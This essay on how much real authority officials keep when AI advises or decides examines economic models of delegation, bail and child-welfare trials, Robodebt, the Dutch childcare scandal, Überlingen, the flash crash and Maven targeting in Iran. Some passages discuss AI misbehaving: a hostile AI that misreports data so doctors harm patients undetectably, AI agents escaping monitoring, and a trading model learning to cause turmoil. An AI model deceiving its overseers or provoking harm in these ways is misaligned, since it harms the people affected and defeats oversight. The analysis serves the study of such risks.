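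Where effort does fall sharply, Athey and colleagues find that the department may prefer a worse AI to a better one. It may even want an AI whose recommendations its officers dislike, because the officers will then do more research to avoid them. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives Athey's example of managers who like to hire people who resemble them. An unbiased AI may provoke these managers into reading every application to argue for their own candidates. If the AI can overrule them, it removes the bias but also their motivation to read the applications. Athey told Miller that a firm might sometimes keep people in charge of decisions that an AI would make better, "because that motivates them to pay attention".

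These results describe how rational people would behave, and the experiments on deference test whether officials behave this way. The model also covers only a single decision and leaves out skills that fade with disuse, so an officer in the model who stops making an effort could start again tomorrow.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

In the basic version of the model by Athey and colleagues, the AI either gives the right answer or makes no recommendation. Real systems also give wrong answers, and departments often keep officers on to catch them. Motivating officers to do this becomes harder as the errors become rarer.

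Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", which Knowledge at Wharton summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A person who checks a very reliable system spends most of her effort confirming answers that were already right, so her employer has to offer more and more to keep her alert. The employer may instead delay the AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The problem is smaller if the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which answers to check.

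In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. In their model, a worker checks the answers of an AI that errs with probability p. The employer can see whether an answer is correct but not how hard she tried, and can't fine her. Suppose she catches an error with probability equal to her effort, effort costs her half its square, and she earns R for each correct answer. The effort that maximizes her pay minus that cost is pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1%, and 500 if it errs 0.1%.

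More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy and rewards more correct answers, the pay needed for a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. This result also covers schemes that use random spot checks or comparisons with other workers.

Their solution is to plant errors. If 5% of tasks contain a deliberate mistake and the worker earns 10 for each one she corrects, her optimal effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The bonus costs the employer 0.25 per task on average. The method works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from ordinary cases. If an officer missed a planted error, a benefits department would also have to correct it before it reached a real claimant.

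Few officials earn a bonus for each correct decision. Their reasons for checking are more likely to be professional duty, interest in the work and fear of blame, which the payment model leaves out. Fear of blame may weaken in the same way as the incentive from a bonus, because both depend on errors that hardly ever happen, but a sense of duty need not weaken when errors are rare.

Athey and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop this assumption. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among projects that she completes with an AI's help. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less effort on each project, completes more of them, and produces more in total. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If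 she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

Qi and Wang reach a more hopeful result than Athey and colleagues for people who judge the AI correctly, because the worker Qi and Wang describe can spend the effort she saves on other projects. A department could therefore avoid some of the loss by giving officers other useful work and telling them how reliable the system is on each kind of case. The officers would still have less control over the cases that the AI handles.

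### What the model leaves out

The AI in the model by Athey and colleagues has no aims of its own. It always recommends the department's favourite, so any control the officer loses passes to the department. In Aghion and Tirole's original model, an AI with different aims would be an agent with a low α. But that model assumes the principal knows α, and Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that this is unrealistic for AI. Nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents*, because developers can't write down everything they want from it, just as a contract can't cover every event.

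This uncertainty affects how much a principal should delegate. Herrmann and colleagues show that she should let an AI decide every kind of question only if its values match hers almost perfectly and she trusts its beliefs completely. She may do well to delegate a particular kind of question even to an AI whose values differ a good deal from hers, if it is sufficiently better informed than she is. This result supports giving a system authority over one field at a time.

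Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider the worst case, an AI that may want to do harm. Suppose a risky medical treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%, and doctors can't tell them apart. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, so without more information doctors should treat nobody and get 0. The AI receives data that, unknown to the doctors, separates the two groups exactly. An honest AI reports this, and the doctors treat the right 40%, for an average payoff of 0.4. A hostile AI reports that treatment would help two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. This agrees with the known 40% average, so the doctors can't detect the lie, and they treat the 60% who are harmed, for an average payoff of −0.6.

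Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the information the AI receives. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment and the AI gets data that singles out just 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly, though it can also do less good. A benefits department could similarly let a system flag only a small, well-defined group of claims. This would limit the system's real authority without relying on officers to notice when it is wrong.

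Limits of this kind cover only harms that somebody has thought of. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* points out that in some well-known accounts of AI catastrophe, the principal doesn't know that the agent's harmful action is possible. Economists rarely model such cases. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

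The model also has only one principal, although a department is itself supposed to serve the public. Korinek (2026) in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* separates whether an AI achieves its operator's goals from whether it serves society's. A screening algorithm can be efficient for its operator and still treat people unfairly.

In the worked example, putting the AI in charge can help the department while hurting the public. Suppose the public gets 1 from the officer's favourite outcome and only 0.5 from the department's, perhaps because the department cares too much about cutting costs. At E = 0.9, putting the AI in charge raises the department's payoff from 0.8, its level without an AI, to 0.908. The public's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. If the officers were prejudiced and the department was not, the public could gain instead. The model doesn't establish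 which case is more likely, but the department's payoff alone doesn't show whether the public is better off.

The public is also a weak supervisor. Aghion and Tirole find that when many principals share the benefit of a decision, each has less reason to investigate and tends to leave it to the others. This usually gives the agent more real authority. When millions of citizens share the benefit of a slightly better fraud model, hardly anyone gains enough to study it.

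*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats the public as the ultimate principal. In its experiment, people in Britain saw descriptions of tax, benefits and bail decisions made with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge. The experiment measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually have.

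Finally, the model treats each decision separately, but one system may repeat the same error across many cases. Suppose that officers wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, and that their errors are independent. The chance that three officers in a row refuse the same valid claim is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three follow one system that wrongly refuses the same 10% of valid claims every time, the chance is one in ten. An appeal offers little protection if the person who hears it relies on the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so a department's choice of supplier may decide some claims.

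Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that people exaggerate the danger of decision-makers sharing one algorithm. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, the number of jobs stays the same, so no more people are unemployed than if employers used different ones. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. The argument about unemployment depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They accept that if every employer hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, applicants would have a better chance of being hired with several algorithms than with one. Government benefits are closer to the threshold case, since valid claims don't compete for limited places.

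## Do officials defer to machine advice, and is the advice better?

Economic models predict that officials will check a system's advice less as the system improves. In field experiments so far, risk scores have had only a modest effect on the decisions of judges and caseworkers, who move towards the score in a small share of cases and often overrule it. But most of these scores come from simple formulas that are only moderately accurate, so the experiments are a poor guide to how officials would treat a system that clearly outperforms them.

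### Judges and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go free without paying or must first post cash bail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal record to score how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

To tell deference from mere agreement, researchers need comparable cases in which the judge doesn't see the recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four Utah counties that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA for each person arrested. The judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal record they looked up. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses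 an earlier trial of the same design, with a single judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The table shows how often the judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation, calculated from the figures in each paper.

| | Utah | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,855 | 1,891 |
| Agreement when the judge did not see the PSA | 42.3% | 69.9% |
| Agreement when the judge saw the PSA | 48.3% | 75.5% |
| Difference | 6.0 points | 5.6 points |

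On balance, the PSA changed about one decision in 17 in each trial. Most of the agreement between judges and the PSA would have happened without it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the Wisconsin judge followed the PSA 70% of the time after seeing it. In the trial's own figures, 70% is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen it.

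The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the same judges handled cases with the PSA shown and cases with it hidden. They could have learned how the PSA treats certain records and applied this when they couldn't see it.

Researchers have a harder time establishing whether the advice improved decisions, because nobody can observe what a person who stayed in jail would have done if released. Random assignment still lets them estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not make the Wisconsin judge more accurate. Following the PSA every time would have been worse, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

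In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Of the people the PSA recommended releasing without bail, 20% were released that way when the judges didn't see the recommendation and 28% when they did. Imai and colleagues show that whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs needless bail against new crime, and that decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

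Machine advice can have a small effect on average but a large effect in close cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in a journal in 2025). The share of people the judges released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

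Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges were right to overrule the algorithm. The judges did so in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They could make this comparison because the city assigned cases to lenient and strict judges more or less at random.

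Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to poor predictors such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more unrelated low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

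The Wisconsin result might therefore reflect one unusually good judge, though the tools and measures also differed. If judges vary this much, requiring all of them to follow the algorithm loses the best judges' knowledge, while letting them all overrule it keeps the others' mistakes.

None of these algorithms is very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools, which gave a higher risk score to a person who went on to offend than to one who didn't 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, but judges have less reason to rely on these tools than on one that is nearly always right.

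Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts. It used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and searched a library of Pakistani legal documents. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One got the assistant and training in how to use it, one got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and one got only the general training. Access combined with targeted training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3% with no obvious drop in quality, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The increase doesn't show how much the assistant shaped the judges' conclusions.

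### Caseworkers

In child protection, a predictive score helped officials even though they did not simply follow it. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions in which they could see it.

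Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams didn't carry out more investigations overall, or investigate more of the children with high scores. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have summarised a family's history for them, which left more time for the new allegation. The algorithm didn't use the new allegation, so the workers and the algorithm had different information. The evidence for better outcomes is not overwhelming, since the result for the main combined measure of harm only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046).

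Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The estimate relies on simulation, because the county could not lawfully let the algorithm decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the workers kept real authority, and the score mostly changed what they discussed.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of similar discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm puts too much weight on the past. This objection may be sound, but a caseworker can raise it against nearly any score she dislikes.

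### What a human reviewer adds

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together only partly support the assumption, often made by governments, that a decision improves when a person reviews it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured each difference in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scoring.

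People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

The same researchers found this pattern in 2024, in 370 results from 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 results, adding AI improved people's work by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses came in decision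 tasks, while people who used AI to create content gained. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect. The 2026 update, which covers almost entirely different and more recent studies, suggests that the shortfall has persisted.

An official who gets help from AI will therefore usually decide better than before. But a department that adds an official to check an AI may get worse decisions than the AI would make alone, if the AI was better than the official to begin with. In yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules. If the system is right 90% of the time, it will be wrong in about 10% of cases picked at random, so she has to be more than five times as good as chance at finding its errors. If it's right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 50 times as good.

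These averages come from very different tasks, and most of the participants were not officials deciding real cases. AI agents found the papers for the 2026 update and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing the combination with the better performer also slightly understates the benefit of combining them, because luck partly determines which of the two scored higher in a given experiment.

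Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation that other features of the experiments could explain. The Colorado trial fits this pattern, since workers judged the new allegation while the algorithm summarised the past. A reviewer who has only the information the system used has less to add. She may still be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving claimants someone to talk to, but the experiments don't measure that.

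### Following too much and too little

Officials sometimes defer too much to a system, accepting its mistakes, and sometimes too little, rejecting its correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which the median score on diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from advice that was much better than their own judgment.

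Psychologists long disagreed about whether people distrust or prefer advice from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to follow it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust once they see it fail. In later work cited in *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers even slightly. Officers may therefore rely more on a score if their department lets them adjust it.

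Officials who notice errors can also become more selective without rejecting the system altogether. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline whose risk-scoring tool produced some wrong scores because of a software glitch. After the hotline adopted the tool, staff decisions generally moved closer to its recommendations, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, possibly because they had other information about the families.

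Officials also consider who will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant goes on to offend. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without changing her mind about the defendant.

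Concern for reputation can also make people less willing to follow AI advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. These workers were not officials, but a benefits officer might similarly worry about looking replaceable. Whether she follows AI advice too much or too little may depend on whether her manager is more likely to criticise her for ignoring it or for relying on it.

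Officials who must justify rejecting a machine's recommendation, but not accepting it, are likely to accept it more often because that takes less effort. The rule would discourage good and bad overrides alike. Requiring reasons for accepting as well would remove the difference in effort but add paperwork.

Evidence on officials is thinnest for workload. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that busy people respond differently to decision aids, but the Utah and Wisconsin trials varied only whether the judge saw the score, not the judge's workload. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that algorithmic recommendations in Virginia's courts lost influence over time, which counts against the idea that judges gradually come to rely on them.

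### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme let an inaccurate calculation, which involved no AI, determine hundreds of thousands of welfare debts. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes how the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

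The scheme relied on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. If the averaged income suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

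The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, The New Daily (2023) reports. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The Federal Court found it unlawful that year.

Averaging could not outperform a trained officer who had the claimant's payslips, but the department treated the average as better evidence than the fortnightly income people had reported. A system can therefore gain authority if an agency assumes it is better, or acts as though it were.

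### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a model that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, ordered them to repay thousands of euros, and treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Parents could be accused of fraud for a minor mistake, such as sending in a document late. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

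The evidence that officials deferred to a machine is weaker here than in Australia. A risk score can lead officials to suspect a family, but it doesn't determine how much the family must repay. Officials may also have accepted high scores more readily for people they already distrusted, in which case the model reinforced their judgment rather than replacing it.

### Did people choose these outcomes?

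On another reading of both scandals, ministers and officials chose the outcomes and the software merely carried them out. Official inquiries in both countries strongly support this reading. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers seeking savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so at least some of those in charge knew about the flaw and were not innocently trusting a computer.

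The Dutch parliamentary inquiry likewise looked mainly at people. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"), first concludes that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending laws laid the basis for much of the misery. The committee's chair, van Nispen (2024), told parliament that all three branches of the state had been blind. Stricter fraud laws had led agencies to act harshly against often innocent mistakes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

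This reading explains why the schemes began and why they lasted, and it fits Samuel's view that a machine only carries out what people put into it. But it doesn't explain who controlled the individual decisions. No Australian minister examined a particular person's income and concluded that they owed money, and in the automated cases no officer did either. Staff lost control of each case to the averaging rule, which ministers and senior officials still controlled and were able to end in 2019. The software therefore shifted real authority upwards within the government.

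Without the software, ministers could have ordered staff to average incomes by hand, and the debts would have been just as unlawful. But staff would have needed far longer to reach 381,000 people, and each officer would have had a chance to notice that the sums made no sense. Even then, the scheme might have continued. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed repeated warnings from public servants, victims and lawyers, though the statement comes from the political party that opposed those ministers.

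The Dutch effort to compensate parents shows that a government can also misjudge many cases without an algorithm. In June, NL Times (2026) reported newspaper findings that some 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. Officials had assumed their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. The ministry now says it can't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

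## What happens when decisions come faster than people can review them?

An officer can spend a month reviewing a welfare debt if her department lets her. In other fields, decisions take effect within seconds, or there are too many for anyone to review each one properly. Officials may then have the right to overrule a system but no chance to do it, even if they distrust the system and want to check its decisions.

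Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog, but it doesn't help when decisions take effect before anyone can finish reviewing them. If a review takes ten minutes and a decision takes effect in one, extra reviewers can't stop it in time. An organisation has more options when the problem is volume. Suppose a system makes 5,000 proposals a day and a proper review takes an hour. A hundred reviewers on ten-hour shifts can review 1,000 of them, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a day. The organisation can hire another 400 reviewers, check one proposal in five, cut each review to 12 minutes, or set the system to make fewer proposals.

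When decisions come too fast for anyone to review, real authority moves from the person on duty to the people who write the rules, because people can act only before or after the decision. Beforehand, they can limit what the system may do and settle who gives way when a person and a machine disagree. These limits cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, which is why Wiener in 1960 wanted owners to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. Afterwards, people can audit the results, compensate victims and change the rules, but repair works only if the harm can be undone.

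### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes while his colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed flight from a second workstation. Technicians had taken the main phone lines and part of the conflict-warning system out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but couldn't reach him by phone.

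About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. TCAS units on two aircraft exchange signals so that one climbs while the other descends. The Russian crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instruction, repeated his order. The cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

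Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation concluded in 2004 that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Russian crew followed his instruction even though it contradicted TCAS. The bureau also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Russian airline's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The international procedures didn't state clearly enough what a pilot should do when the controller and TCAS disagreed.

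In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, amended its procedures for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board aircraft. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

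This rule openly gives a machine's instruction priority over a person's. Accuracy is part of the case for it, since TCAS had better information than the controller about what each crew had been told. But the crews also needed to follow compatible instructions. If both had followed TCAS, the planes would have separated. They would probably also have missed each other if the Russian crew had descended and the cargo crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. With less than a minute left, nobody had time to negotiate, so everyone needed to know beforehand whose instruction came first.

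The human review also failed for reasons other than speed. Skyguide, the air traffic company, had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three of its managers and a project leader of negligent homicide. The court could hold them responsible because their arrangements had left one controller to notice the conflict alone.

### The flash crash

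On 6 May 2010, automated trading drove American share prices down and back up in little more than half an hour. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

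High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. Fast automated traders bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. No one at the fund had to make a new decision, because the rule the fund had set beforehand left out the price.

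At 2:45:28 p.m., after the contract had fallen 1.7% in 15 seconds, the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Cancelling the trades undid much of the damage, but no audit could have undone the collision at Überlingen.

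People still dispute how much the fund's program mattered. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with large orders he meant to cancel. The remedy, a trading halt, didn't require settling the dispute, because it is triggered by how fast prices move, whatever the cause.

The United States already had market-wide halts, introduced after the crash of 1987, but prices hadn't fallen far enough in 2010 to trigger them. Regulators added five-minute pauses for individual shares, and later price bands around each share's recent average. They also lowered the market-wide thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

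Halts can also make market disorder worse. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading. People therefore still have to choose the thresholds that trigger halts and revise them with experience.

Financial supervisors expect AI to make this harder. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised authorities to consider new or modified trading halts for crashes that AI might cause. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that firms using similar models might all sell at once. It also said a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. A price limit would catch the resulting fall, but it wouldn't show the supervisor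 that a model had helped cause it.

### How many targets did Maven produce?

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the main software the American military uses to find and choose targets. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

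Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the Iran war. It attributes these figures to comments made to the magazine Wired by an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon.

The 5,000 figure more likely describes what Maven could handle than what it produced in Iran. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an anonymous official of the same agency in Manson's book on Maven, who credited computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it another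 five times faster. Starting from 100 targets a day, these gains would give 5,000.

American forces struck far fewer targets than that. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS estimates reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The monitoring group Airwars conservatively estimated 1,000 targets a day at the start of the war, even with Israel's strikes included.

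The table shows how much time each figure would leave for review by a hypothetical staff of 100 people working ten-hour shifts, or 60,000 minutes a day in total.

| Targets per day | What the figure counts | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Targets that Maven could process | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | Targets struck by US forces on the first day | 1 hour |
| 300 to 500 | Targets struck by US forces after three weeks | 2 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes |

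Twelve minutes is also the total for everyone who looks at a target. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander share it equally, each has less than two and a half minutes. The lower figures make the process look somewhat better than it is, because staff also have to review the proposals they reject.

Real teams can be much smaller. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had about 20 people, and the earlier one had more than 2,000. If 20 people worked ten-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get an average of 12 minutes of one person's time.

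Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He compared the Iraq war, where 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets, with one person handling twice as many in two weeks. That would cut the labor per target more than a thousandfold, yet Sankar spoke of making soldiers 50 times more productive. Because his figures are so inconsistent, they are better treated as a sales pitch than as a measurement.

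### Who approved the strikes?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No public evidence shows that Maven ordered a strike by itself.

But final approval is only one part of a targeting decision. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes a decision cycle in which people were involved at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three, and at one more the person only supervised. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before language models became central to the system. She also points out that American policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which a supervisor might satisfy, and doesn't require a person to approve each use of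 force.

Manson also told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had picked them. Although he formally approved each target, he had hardly any real authority over the list. One man's account can't establish how common this is. That would require the military to publish how long staff spend on each target and how many sources they use to confirm it.

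CSIS is more favourable, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It cites Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project, who said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. That left 18 minutes of a ten-hour day for analysis. If software took over even a tenth of the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, staff would have more than four times as long to analyse the data. Maven can therefore give people more time for review, unless commanders use the time saved to strike more targets or employ fewer analysts.

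### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

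The mistake began years before there was any time pressure. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, and nobody corrected the entry.

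Rushed planning then left fewer chances to catch the error. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the error.

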